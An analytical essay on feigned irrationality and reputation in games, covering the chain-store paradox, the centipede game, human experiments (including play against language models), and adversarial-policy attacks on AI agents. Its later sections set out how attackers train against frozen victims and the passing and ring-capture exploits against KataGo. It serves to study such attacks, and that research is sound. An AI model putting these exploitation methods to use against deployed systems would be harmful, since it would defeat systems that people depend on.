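One way to make a threat believable is to give up the choice to back down, for example by signing a contract that makes retreat ruinous. Another is to seem like a person who doesn't weigh consequences. Schelling suggested that a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

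In the game of Chicken, even a 1% chance that the other driver will keep going no matter what makes stopping the better choice. A driver can therefore win by creating a slight suspicion of madness.

The same trick would not help an attacker in the three-door game. A threat works because the target wants to avoid an outcome that is bad for both players, and a two-player zero-sum game has no such outcome. In the three-door game, an attacker can gain from pretending to reason badly only by misleading a defender who learns from its behaviour.

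### The chain-store paradox

Schelling's argument is incomplete. If pretending to be irrational helps, a sensible opponent should expect sensible people to pretend, and should give less weight to behavior that looks irrational. In 1978 Reinhard Selten found a game in which this skepticism seems to make the strategy useless.

A chain store has branches in 20 towns. One town at a time, a local business decides whether to open a competing shop, and everyone sees what happens. If a rival enters, the chain can share the market or fight a price war that hurts both. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs, where a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1.

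| In each town | Entrant gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a |
| Entrant enters, chain shares | b | 0 |
| Entrant enters, chain fights | b − 1 | −1 |

By common sense, the chain should fight early. With a = 2, if it fights the first three entrants, deters the next 14 and shares with the last three, it earns −3 + 28 = 25, compared with 0 if it always shares and everyone enters.

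Backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first, gives the opposite answer. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the last rival enters. Fighting in the second-to-last town can't change that result, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter and the chain never fights.

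Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out a strange consequence of this argument. Even if the chain has fought every rival so far, the argument still implies that the next one should enter and expect no fight. Because the argument assumes that entrants are certain of the chain's motives, they learn nothing from its past behaviour, and the chain cannot build a reputation.

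### What a small doubt does

In Kreps and Wilson's version, the only change is that the entrants think there is a small probability that the chain gains more by fighting than by sharing, perhaps because it enjoys fighting. We call such a chain "fierce" and a chain with the payoffs in the table "ordinary".

In the last town an ordinary chain shares and a fierce one fights. If the entrant's belief that the chain is fierce is p, entering earns on average

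(1 − p)b + p(b − 1) = b − p,

so the last entrant stays out if p is above b.

If p is below b in the second-to-last town, the last entrant will come in unless something raises its suspicions. An ordinary chain can't always fight here, because the last entrant would then learn nothing from a fight about which kind of chain it faced, its belief would stay below b, and the chain would gain nothing by fighting. The chain can't always share either, because a fight would then prove that it was fierce, and an ordinary chain could fight at a cost of 1 to gain a. In equilibrium it fights just often enough for a fight to raise the last entrant's belief to exactly b. That leaves the last entrant indifferent after a fight, and it stays out with probability 1/a.

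Let F be the overall probability that entry in this town meets a fight. A fierce chain always fights, so by Bayes' rule the belief after a fight is p/F. Setting this equal to b gives F = p/b. Entering the second-to-last town therefore earns b − p/b, which is positive only if p is below b². The same step applies further back. With n entrants left, a fight has to raise the belief to bⁿ⁻¹, so the next entrant stays out if

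p > bⁿ.

The threshold shrinks fast. For b = 1/2 it is as follows.

| Entrants left | Belief above which the next one stays out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

So with ten entrants left, the next rival stays out if it puts the chance that the chain is fierce above 1 in 1,024. At exactly 1 in 1,024, it is indifferent between entering and staying out.

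In Selten's 20-town game with b = 1/2 and a starting belief of 1 in 10, the first 17 rivals stay out and the third from last enters, because 1/10 is above 1/16 and below 1/8. An ordinary chain then fights one time in three. If it shares, everyone knows it is ordinary and the last two rivals enter as well. If it fights, the belief rises from 1/10 to 1/4, and the next rival is indifferent about entering. An ordinary chain expects to earn 17a overall, all of it from the 17 towns where no rival enters.

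The entrants think it 90% likely that the chain is ordinary, but they are right to stay out, because with many towns left an ordinary chain would fight as surely as a fierce one. Recognising the pretence therefore doesn't protect an opponent while the pretender still has good reason to keep it up. Successful feigned irrationality is also hard to observe, because entrants stay out and the chain almost never has to fight.

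### How often a pretender has to prove it

Milgrom and Roberts reach similar results without a chain that likes fighting. In their model, fighting always costs the chain money, but the entrants think there is a small chance that the chain follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone. A large firm might follow such a rule because its managers have conflicting aims, or because it is playing a bigger game that the entrants can't see.

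They then ask how many rivals a chain that fights everyone will face. Suppose unopposed entry is worth 1, entry that meets a fight is worth 0, and every rival could earn at least 0.75 elsewhere. A rival enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 1 in 4. If the chain then fights, rivals' belief that it follows the fixed rule more than quadruples under Bayes' rule. A belief that starts at 1 in 1,000 can quadruple only four times, because a fifth time would take it above 1. The chain therefore fights at most four times, whether there are 20 towns or 20,000. The limit is nine fights if the belief starts at one in a million, and 14 if it starts at one in a billion.

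This limits how long an agent facing a possible madman can have only a small doubt about the opponent's sanity. It also shows how easily a patient adversary can build a reputation with anyone who updates beliefs correctly.

Knowing that the chain would lose money by fighting doesn't protect an entrant either. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two entrants in which the chain and the first entrant both know this, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The first entrant still stays out, because the second may be in doubt and the chain would feign madness by fighting the first to maintain that doubt. In their example, a fight costs the chain 0.2 and has an even chance of preserving a monopoly worth 1, so the chain gains 0.3 on average.

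### Where the reputation models are weak

Kreps and Wilson concede that they made reputations fragile on purpose. After one peaceful response, rivals permanently regard the chain as ordinary, which makes its reputation more valuable to protect. They also gave only one side a reason to pretend. In their second model, a single rival can return repeatedly and may itself be the kind that always enters. Both sides then have a reputation to protect, and they play a long game of Chicken. At each stage, each side probably holds out but has a small chance of giving in, and both expect to lose money in the early rounds. If the rivals are instead different businesses that each appear once, they mostly lose the incentive to pretend, because a rival with only one decision to make gains little by acting tough.

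Milgrom and Roberts's most important reservation is that a theorist may be able to get any result at all by choosing the right small uncertainty. They suspect this but have no proof, and they add that nothing in game theory helps with the choice. An entrant who suspected that the chain would never fight would behave quite differently from one who suspected it of being fierce. Milgrom and Roberts include that possibility too, and find that it only encourages entrants to test the chain early. They suggest keeping only those suspicions that the resulting behaviour would not refute, but they don't develop the idea.

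Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, had proposed a blunter solution, in which players treat the game as a one-person decision problem, assign a probability to every later move by any player, and work backwards. Adversarial risk analysis now takes a similar approach. Kreps and Wilson object that such probabilities are ad hoc, but admit that their own model only moves the ad hoc assumption from what people will do to what people know. Under either approach, somebody designing an agent has to specify which kinds of irrationality are possible, and an adversary will look for a kind that was left out.

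### What to believe after a move that theory excludes

Backward induction assumes that everyone is rational, which seems to remove the need for such a list, but it runs into trouble when a player makes a move that this assumption rules out. Sugden (1991) illustrates this problem with a short version of Rosenthal's centipede game. Ann and Bob take turns, and on each turn the player either stops the game or pays £1 so that the other player receives £10.

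| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 0 | 0 |
| Ann pays, Bob stops | −1 | 10 |
| Ann pays, Bob pays, Ann stops | 9 | 9 |
| Ann pays, Bob pays, Ann pays | 8 | 19 |

At the last turn, Ann would stop because she prefers £9 to £8. Bob foresees this, so he would stop before then with £10 rather than pay and end with £9. Ann foresees that and stops immediately. Both get nothing, though each could have had £9.

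Now suppose Ann pays anyway, even though Bob had a proof that she wouldn't. Sugden says Bob must conclude that Ann is irrational, or that she thinks he is, or that she thinks he thinks she is. If Bob gives probability p to her paying again at the last turn, then paying now earns him 9(1 − p) + 19p = 9 + 10p. This is more than 10 if p is above 0.1, so in that case Bob pays and Ann ends up with 9 instead of 0. Her first payment looked irrational, but it could have been profitable. The assumptions describe only rational players, so they don't limit how large p can be. Sugden concludes that the argument lacks the theory of irrational behaviour it needs.

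Game theorists have argued about this since the 1980s. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, drew attention to games in which a move may give the other players information, and questioned whether rational players would keep using backward induction after someone had departed from it. Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, challenged the assumption that players can count on one another's rationality in later rounds. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, argued that rationality cannot remain a common belief throughout every possible play of a game, so departing from the backward-induction strategy can be rational even if everyone starts out believing in everyone's rationality.

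Robert Aumann took the other side. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), he proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it and so on, play follows the backward-induction path. Critics replied that the proof depends on what players would do at points that rational play never reaches. In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), Aumann calls that criticism unsound and avoids the issue for the centipede game. He assumes only that players choose rationally at the turns they actually get, and that this is common knowledge at the start. If the last turn that play could reach under these assumptions weren't the first, whoever moved just before it would have known that the game was about to end there, and would have earned more by stopping one turn sooner. Continuing would then have been irrational, which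 contradicts the assumption, so the last turn that play can reach is the first, and Ann stops there.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't help Bob because it assumes that rationality is common knowledge, which is not the case once Ann has paid. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, traces a related dispute between Aumann and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to their different interpretations of the phrase "if the player were to reach this point". Roughly, one can imagine the point being reached without changing one's opinion of the other player, or treat reaching it as evidence about that player. Halpern gives a model in which both results are true. Binmore himself later argued, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim can stand if "knowledge" is given a suitable meaning.

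When an agent reaches a turn that rational play would have ruled out, it has evidence that its adversary may not be rational. *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) shows what the agent needs in order to keep using backward induction anyway. Each player must know that the others will be rational at later turns, but need not think they were rational at earlier ones. The agent must therefore expect flawless play from now on, however many blunders it has seen. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* proposes a weaker condition, that players do not believe they will be irrational later, but a run of apparently senseless moves would give them reason to believe this.

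### A slip, a different goal or a plan

Selten's trembling hand, in which players sometimes choose an action by accident, is one way to keep assuming that an opponent is rational after an odd move. It treats each odd move as an isolated slip that has no bearing on the next one. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* accepts that this reading is logically consistent but doubts that it is right. Accidents become a less plausible explanation when the odd move is repeated. If someone slips one time in a hundred, the chance that they open door C by accident five times in a row is about one in ten billion.

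The other possibilities are that the player wants something different from what the payoffs suggest, as the fierce chain does, or that the player is rational and wants to seem irrational. The best reply depends on which explanation is correct and on the game.

| Reading of the odd move | Bob, after Ann pays | Next rival, after an early fight | Defender, after a run of attacks on C |
|---|---|---|---|
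| A slip | Stops, takes 10 | Enters | Keeps the equilibrium mix |
| A different goal | Pays, hopes for 19 | Stays out | Guards C |
| A plan to mislead | Stops, takes 10 | Stays out until few towns remain | Guards A |

Bob should treat a schemer like someone who slipped, since both will stop at the last turn. The chain's rival should instead treat a schemer like a real fanatic, since both will fight. So no general rule such as "ignore odd moves" or "take odd moves seriously" is right for all three columns.

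When Bob can't tell which reading is true, the method of Kreps and Wilson gives him a consistent answer if he can assign each a probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Ann is a type who always pays. In equilibrium, a rational Ann pays at her first turn about 9% of the time. If she does pay, Bob puts the chance that she is rational at 90% and the chance that she will pay again at 10%. He is then indifferent between paying and not paying, and in equilibrium he pays 10% of the time.

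*Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* offers an alternative for an agent that can't quantify its uncertainty. When the other player makes a move that theory rules out, the agent concludes that its model of that player is wrong, stops predicting, and picks the action with the best worst case. Bob stops and takes his guaranteed 10. The defender at the three doors returns to the equilibrium mix and loses at most 0.75 on average, so the policy is sound in zero-sum games. In the chain-store game, however, the same caution keeps every rival out after a single fight, because an agent that always assumes the worst gives in to any opponent who can appear irrational.

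## Laboratory experiments with people

To judge whether an opponent's irrational move is a mistake or deliberate, an agent needs some idea of how common each is. Economists have been collecting evidence on this for decades, mostly by paying students small sums to play simple games. They have found that people rarely think more than two steps ahead, but a fair number will mislead an opponent once they notice that it can be misled.

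### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the best-known of these games, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so two thirds of it can't exceed 66.7, and guessing higher is pointless. If nobody guesses higher than 66.7, the target can't exceed 44.4, and repeating this reasoning lowers the limit toward 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

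Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play four rounds in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of about $13 a round. Each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two-thirds of the group's average won. In the first round the mean guess was 36.73, and one guess in ten was above 67, higher than the target could be. Nobody chose 0, the equilibrium, in this version or in another where the target was half the average. Only 6% of the players in the two versions together chose a number below 10.

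Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, with few in between. Someone who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should choose about 33, which is level 1 in level-k terms. Someone who expects others to reason that way should choose about 22, which is level 2. At most 10% of players reasoned at level 3 or higher.

The best guess would have been about 25, so an agent that expected everyone to reason perfectly and chose the equilibrium strategy would have lost. It would have done worse than an agent that expected very little reasoning. The guarantee for equilibrium play in two-player zero-sum games doesn't apply to a group of 15.

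Guesses fell in later rounds, and by the fourth the group averages were between 3 and 17. Nagel found that the most common choice stayed about two steps below the previous round's average, which suggests that people weren't reasoning more deeply. She thinks they adjusted towards whatever would have won last time.

Some players also made odd choices deliberately. In a third version the target was four thirds of the average, which pushes guesses up towards 100, and 68% of players chose exactly 100 in the last round. Some of the others wrote that they were trying to pull the average back down, or that their share of a split prize would be too small to make the obvious answer worthwhile. Nagel knew this only because she had invited written comments, and an agent that saw only the numbers could have mistaken these players for poor reasoners.

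### When doubting the other player is no excuse

A guess of 33 is ambiguous for a similar reason. It may come from someone who never thought of 0, or from someone who did but doubts the others will. The difference matters to an agent because only the second player would switch to 0 against an opponent known to be strong.

Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior*, separated the two by having people play in pairs. The target, two thirds of the average, is then always closer to the lower number because it lies below the midpoint between the two choices. If one player picks 0 and the other 50, the target is 16.7 and 0 wins. No number therefore does better than 0, whatever the other player picks.

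Only 13 of 132 students, about 10%, chose 0 in the first round, and 21% chose a number above 50. Economists at conferences did better, but only 37% of them chose 0, according to Grosskopf and Nagel's 2008 article *The Two-Person Beauty Contest*.

The students then played nine more rounds with the same partner. By the tenth round, 74% of those who saw their partner's number after each round chose 0, compared with 26% of those who learned just whether they had won and 25% of those who learned nothing. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that people reached 0 by adapting to what they saw rather than by working it out. The behavior of participants who had first played four rounds in a large group supports this. Their numbers had been falling, but they raised them when they moved to pairs, which could only hurt them.

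*The control of game form recognition in experiments* instead attributes the same failure to instructions and procedures, and finds that people had not understood how their choices led to payoffs. On this view, a senseless move can be a reasonable answer to a game that the player has misread. An agent would then do better to ask what the player thinks the rules are than to assume that the player is choosing at random.

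### Do people change their play for a machine?

People seem to think about who they are playing. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates. In the paper's own experiment, 72 students at a university laboratory played the guessing game in groups of three for a prize of £3. Each student played once against two other students and once against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2.

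The mean guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38% guessed higher, by about 7. The share choosing 0 was 4% against people and 15% against the models. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize, and the last expected the models to cooperate at least with each other.

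Barak and Costa-Gomes report that the students who changed their play in this way were disproportionately the strongest reasoners, identified mainly by whether they had found 0 in a two-player game. The paper gives the group's size as 12 in one place and 17 in another. The main result is also less secure than it appears, because every student played against people first and so had more practice when playing against the models. In one session, students played the three-player game against people before any other game. Without that session, the difference in means shrinks to about 4 points and is no longer statistically significant.

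In fact, both models chose 50. Any number below 50 beats two guesses of 50, so the students who overrated the models still won. In a different game, they could have lost the prize by making the same mistake.

### Leading a program astray

Players can shape an opponent's expectations only if a game has more than one round. In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), more than 600 people played 40 rounds against a learning program. Most played over the internet for a place on a high-score table, while 50 played in a laboratory for money.

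Each player ran a firm that competed with a firm run by the program. In every round both chose how much to produce, and the price was 109 minus their combined output, but never below zero. Each unit cost 1 to make. In equilibrium each firm produces 36 units and earns 1,296 per round. The players knew that the program used a fixed method, but not which of the five it was.

| Program | How it chose its output | What happened |
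|---|---|---|
| Best response | Best reply to the person's last output | People led it astray almost at once |
| Fictitious play | Best reply to the person's whole record | People led it astray, but slowly |
| Trial and error | Moved by 4 units, and turned round when profit fell | People led it astray, more so with practice |
| Reinforcement learning | Favoured outputs that had earned well before | A few people won very large sums, mostly by luck |
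| Imitation | Copied whichever firm had earned more last round | It earned more than the people did |

The usual way to exploit the programs was to overproduce round after round. If a person makes 54 units every round, the best reply is 27, and a program that only reacts will end up producing that amount. The person then earns 1,458 per round and the program 729. Against the best-response program, 19% of first-time players and 32% of returning players produced at least 50 units in nearly every round. Fictitious play took longer to exploit because it averages over the whole record and so adjusts slowly. It also kept more of its profit than the other programs.

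One player used a strategy that worked better than steady pressure against the best-response program, repeating a cycle of four outputs: 108, 70, 54 and 42. The cycle works as follows, leaving out the small random variation that Dürsch and colleagues added to the program's choices.

| Person's output | Program's output | Person's profit | Program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 | −33 |
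| 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |

An output of 108 can never make a profit, and it loses money if the other firm produces anything, so on its own it is a senseless move. But the program responds by shutting down for a round, and it needs two more rounds to recover. The person averages 1,520 per round, more than constant pressure earns, and the program averages 421. The best possible four-round cycle earns only 2 more. After two of the games, the player commented "tried to trick him" and "tricked him".

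The highest scores came against the reinforcement-learning program, but they are weak evidence of human cunning. The top player averaged 2,117 per round because the program had happened to get stuck at outputs of around 10. That player described their method as a rule of thumb.

Imitation resisted all this because both firms earn the same profit on each unit, so as long as the price covers the cost, the bigger producer earns more. To get ahead of the imitator, a person has to outproduce it, but the lead never lasts because the imitator copies the larger output in the next round. Imitation is a poor way to make money, though, since the two firms push each other towards outputs at which neither earns anything. People's profits against the imitator were less than half of what they earned against the first three programs in the table. Some returning players seem to have understood this. Among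 them, 16% opened with five rounds of low output, compared with 1% of newcomers, apparently hoping that the program would copy low output too.

These firms can both gain or both lose, but programs that react predictably can also be exploited in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Dürsch and colleagues cite an experiment by Giorgio Coricelli in which people exploited a biased version of fictitious play in such games. In the three-door example, a defender that always guards the door attacked last would lose 2 per round to an attacker who alternated between A and B, compared with 0.75 for an equilibrium defender.

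People competed much less aggressively with one another than with programs. In a similar experiment where people ran both firms, average output was 9% below the equilibrium level, compared with 33% above it against programs. Money explains part of the gap, because participants who were paid for their results in the laboratory produced only 17% above equilibrium against programs. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people care about fairness towards other people, expect them to retaliate, or think them harder to fool, but they did not test these explanations. A designer who studies only how people treat each other will probably underestimate how aggressively they will play against a program.

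### Imitating stubborn bargainers

Producing too much is one way of refusing to give in. Bargaining experiments test such stubbornness more directly, using a model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul. Two people each demand a share of a sum of money. If the demands add up to more than the sum, each waits for the other to give in, and waiting is costly. A few obstinate bargainers never change their demands. An ordinary bargainer can gain by being mistaken for one of them, just as a chain store can gain if its rivals think it might enjoy fighting.

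In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) tested this model in the laboratory and deliberately introduced obstinate types. The other participants copied them, as the theory predicts, but made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than it predicts. The incentive to feign obstinacy therefore affects ordinary people as well as the theory's ideal reasoners, and the extra delay leaves both sides worse off.

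Malik, Mihm and colleagues' *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information* reports a related experiment with bargainers who never backed down. When participants didn't know each other's gender, men were more likely than women to imitate these bargainers. When they knew, the difference disappeared, and pairs of men took longer than other pairs to agree. An opponent's willingness to bluff therefore depends partly on whom they think they are facing, and a single estimate of how many people bluff would be wrong in at least one of these settings.

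### Students and small prizes

Most of the people in these experiments were students, and they had little to gain. The prize in Grosskopf and Nagel's two-player game would buy a coffee in the university cafeteria. Someone with more at stake might think harder or come up with more harmful tricks.

The average guess hardly changes when larger and more varied groups play the guessing game. About 6,000 chess players took part in an online version, and their average guess was 32.2, according to ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*. Skill at looking ahead in chess does not seem to carry over to this game. A Danish newspaper contest with a prize of 5,000 kroner drew 19,196 entries, and only about 2% of them were 0.

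People guess high for different reasons. Grosskopf and Nagel describe newspaper contests in which almost half of the readers who sent in comments had worked out that 0 was the equilibrium. Of those, 80% chose a higher number because they expected other readers to do so. Readers who send in comments are not typical, but their answers are a reason not to conclude from the students that everyone who misses the equilibrium has failed to see it.

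How people are paid can also change how aggressively they play. In further sessions of the experiment with learning programs, participants who received a flat fee played more aggressively, producing about 48 units on average, compared with 42 for those whose pay depended on profit. Play with no money at stake may therefore exaggerate how aggressive people would be with money at risk.

Small stakes may also hide the opposite problem. A student has about an hour to work out an opponent and no copy to practise on, while a determined attacker may have months. One especially determined participant in an experiment by Dürsch and colleagues hacked the computer system and tried to alter the scores, although the only prize was a place on the high-score table.

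### Does a reputation for madness help?

Schelling argued that seeming irrational can make a threat believable. The madman theory applies this idea to national leaders, who face far higher stakes than any laboratory can offer. Nixon is the obvious test case, but not a good one, because the purpose of his 1969 nuclear alert is unclear and the war in Vietnam went on for years afterwards.

The theory also has a gap. A threat has to persuade its target that defiance is dangerous, but also that giving in is safe. Suppose that giving in costs the target c and that the punishment would cost it L. If the target expects punishment with probability a when it resists and with probability b when it gives in, then it should give in only if

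(a − b)L > c.

Suppose the target loses L = 10 if it is attacked and c = 2 if it gives in. Let a be the chance of attack if it resists and b the chance if it gives in. If a sensible leader's threat has a 10% chance of being real, the target resists, because 0.1 × 10 is less than 2. A leader who seems fanatical about this one issue might raise a to 40% and leave b at zero, and the target gives in, because 0.4 × 10 is more than 2. But a leader who seems likely to lash out at anything might raise a to 40% and b to 30%. Giving in then lowers the chance of attack by only 10 percentage points, so the target may as well resist.

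The political scientist Roseanne McManus draws much the same distinction in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), using the cases of Adolf Hitler, Nikita Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi. She separates leaders who seem to pursue extreme goals rationally from those who seem not to weigh consequences at all. She also separates madness that seems confined to a particular situation from madness that seems part of the leader's character. In her view, the most useful reputation is for having extreme goals in one particular situation, which is very different from seeming insane.

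Four cases are too few to test an argument, though they can illustrate it. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), McManus used news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness, and compared how they fared in disputes. Such a reputation tended to hurt general deterrence, making other states more likely to challenge a leader in the first place. In crises already under way, it sometimes hurt as well, though it helped under certain conditions.

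This is the most direct evidence against the theory, and it counts for more than the anecdotes in its favour because it includes leaders whose reputation didn't help them. But it isn't an experiment, and leaders may be called mad because they pick fights they are likely to lose, in which case the reputation would accompany failure without causing it.

Survey experiments avoid that problem by assigning the reputation at random. Joshua Schwartz ran five of them for *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) and found that seeming mad gave a leader a limited advantage over foreign adversaries. It also reduced the leader's support at home, which could weaken the threat if the adversary doubts that the country would follow the leader. Respondents were reacting to imagined crises, so the results show that the mechanism Schelling described can work on an audience, but not that a government under threat would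 respond the same way.

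## Experiments with game-playing programs

A learning program can play millions of games against a copy of the agent it has to beat, which gives it time to find weaknesses that nobody suspected. Gleave and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2019 with simulated robots, and Wang and colleagues later used it against the Go program KataGo.

### Training against a frozen opponent

The attacker freezes the victim's strategy and has a new program play against it, more or less at random at first. In the robot experiments, this program got a positive reward for winning, a negative one for losing or drawing, and none for playing well along the way. After each batch of games, a standard learning algorithm made the moves that led to wins more likely. The attacker needs to observe the victim's actions but doesn't need access to its internal workings.

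Gleave and colleagues defend freezing the victim by pointing out that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, because more training could introduce new faults. A victim that kept learning would be a harder target for this method. But learning alone does not protect a program, as people showed by misleading learning programs in the output game.

The three-door game shows what training adds to random play. The faulty defender described earlier plays the equilibrium mix, except that it always guards C after five attacks on C in a row. An attacker that chooses doors by rolling a die will rarely open C five times in a row, and may not follow up with A when it does. It earns about 0.67 per round, almost exactly what it would earn if the defender had no fault. A program trained against the frozen defender also looks odd, but it can discover that opening C five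 times and then A once exploits the fault and earns 0.92 per round.

Gleave and colleagues took their victims from an earlier project, which had trained them by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. They trained each adversary for 20 million steps, under 3% of the victim's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

### A runner that does better blindfolded

The clearest case is the game in which a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversary, playing the blocker, wins by lying on the ground in a contorted position rather than getting in the way, and the runner falls over without being touched.

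To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. They replaced it in the runner's observations with a fixed value typical of the start of a game, and changed nothing else.

| | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner sees the blocker** | 47% | 86% |
| **Runner can't see the blocker** | 78% | 1% |

The blindfold makes the runner do worse against a normal blocker, as expected. Against the adversary, the runner nearly always loses without the blindfold but wins 99% of the time with it. Extra information can't make an ideal reasoner worse off on average, since the reasoner could always ignore it. The runner's network evidently responds to the blocker's posture in ways that help against normal blockers but that an adversary can exploit.

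The blockers that moved at random or not at all almost never won, although they too were unlike anything in the runner's training. Gleave and colleagues recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and found that random opponents made it almost as unusual as the adversary did. Unfamiliarity alone therefore did not defeat the runner, and the adversary must have found particular postures that did.

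These crude opponents did just as badly in sumo, but that result is less informative. A sumo wrestler that falls over loses immediately, and a robot that goes limp or flails is likely to fall whatever its opponent does. The crude opponents did better in the penalty shoot-out, but that result is also less informative, because a kicker can miss without the goalkeeper doing anything. The runner's game is the best test of the three, because a blocker on the ground can still win if the runner fails.

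The attack also did not always match the 86% result. In sumo, the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time, less than normal opponents did. The attack did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the victim observing fewer joint positions, 15 instead of 24, which gives an adversary less to manipulate. Four-legged robots may also be harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

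### Persuading KataGo to stop too early

The robots were not especially good at their games, so the natural next test was a stronger victim. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point, or liberty, next to it. Either player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Whoever then holds more of the board wins.

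KataGo is about as good as a weak professional when it plays straight from its neural network, without looking ahead. When it does look ahead, the search is usually measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes better than any human at around 128 visits.

The researchers gave the adversary a small network with random settings and first had it play old, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version. The researchers couldn't see the internal settings of KataGo's network, but they could run it on any position to see what it would do. The adversary used those outputs to predict KataGo's replies when it looked ahead, but KataGo couldn't predict the adversary's moves in the same way.

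The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead. Its training used about 20 days of computing on a single graphics processor, 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

1. It secures one corner of the board and lets KataGo take nearly everything else.
2. It leaves a few stray stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could capture them easily but doesn't bother.
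3. KataGo passes, apparently far ahead.
4. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. Under the rules in use, an area with enemy stones still in it doesn't count for KataGo, so the adversary's corner is enough to win.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points, although it was one move away from losing by 86.

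Go players objected that KataGo had won easily by human custom, in which players agree which stones are beyond saving and remove them before counting, and that perhaps it passed because it had learned to play the way people do. Wang and colleagues reply that they used a computer rule set at least as common in KataGo's training as any other, and that they had switched off the optional features that make it pass in a more human way. The network receives the rules as part of its input, so KataGo lost under the rules it was set to play by.

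I think the reply succeeds on the narrow point, but the trick still isn't much of a threat.

The adversary failed completely once KataGo examined 32 or more positions per move. It also lost every game when Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while any useful move remained.

They also repeated the control from the robot experiments, using simple, odd opponents that placed stones at random, worked around the edge of the board, or mirrored KataGo's moves. The edge player won 45% of its games as white against KataGo without look-ahead, mostly because of the bonus points white gets for moving second. An older version of KataGo without look-ahead lost every game to the edge player and the random player. But none of these opponents did well once either version looked ahead, even when it examined only four positions per move.

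### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the version of KataGo that couldn't pass early. This adversary found a different weakness, which doesn't depend on the scoring method.

1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays elsewhere, although it could still save the ring with a simple move.
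4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary set up the small group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, and the expert thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have seen how. In many games, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% until one move before the capture.

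| Positions KataGo examines per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The first two rows are for the version of KataGo that can't pass early. The ordinary version did no better, losing 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits. The figure in the last row comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because at that setting KataGo plays far better than any person and needs over an hour per move on good home hardware.

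This attack took much more computation than the passing trick. Training the adversary took about 2,220 days of computing on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with about half that computation, won 94% of games at 4,096 visits. Most of the computation went to running KataGo's look-ahead during practice. The adversary needed less than 2% as many training games as KataGo.

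### Why more look-ahead was not enough

Looking ahead ought to expose a trap, and with unlimited time it would. KataGo has to choose which continuations to examine, though, and it uses the same network for this that misjudges the ring. Wang and colleagues give the rule. From a position x where it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α π(c) √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

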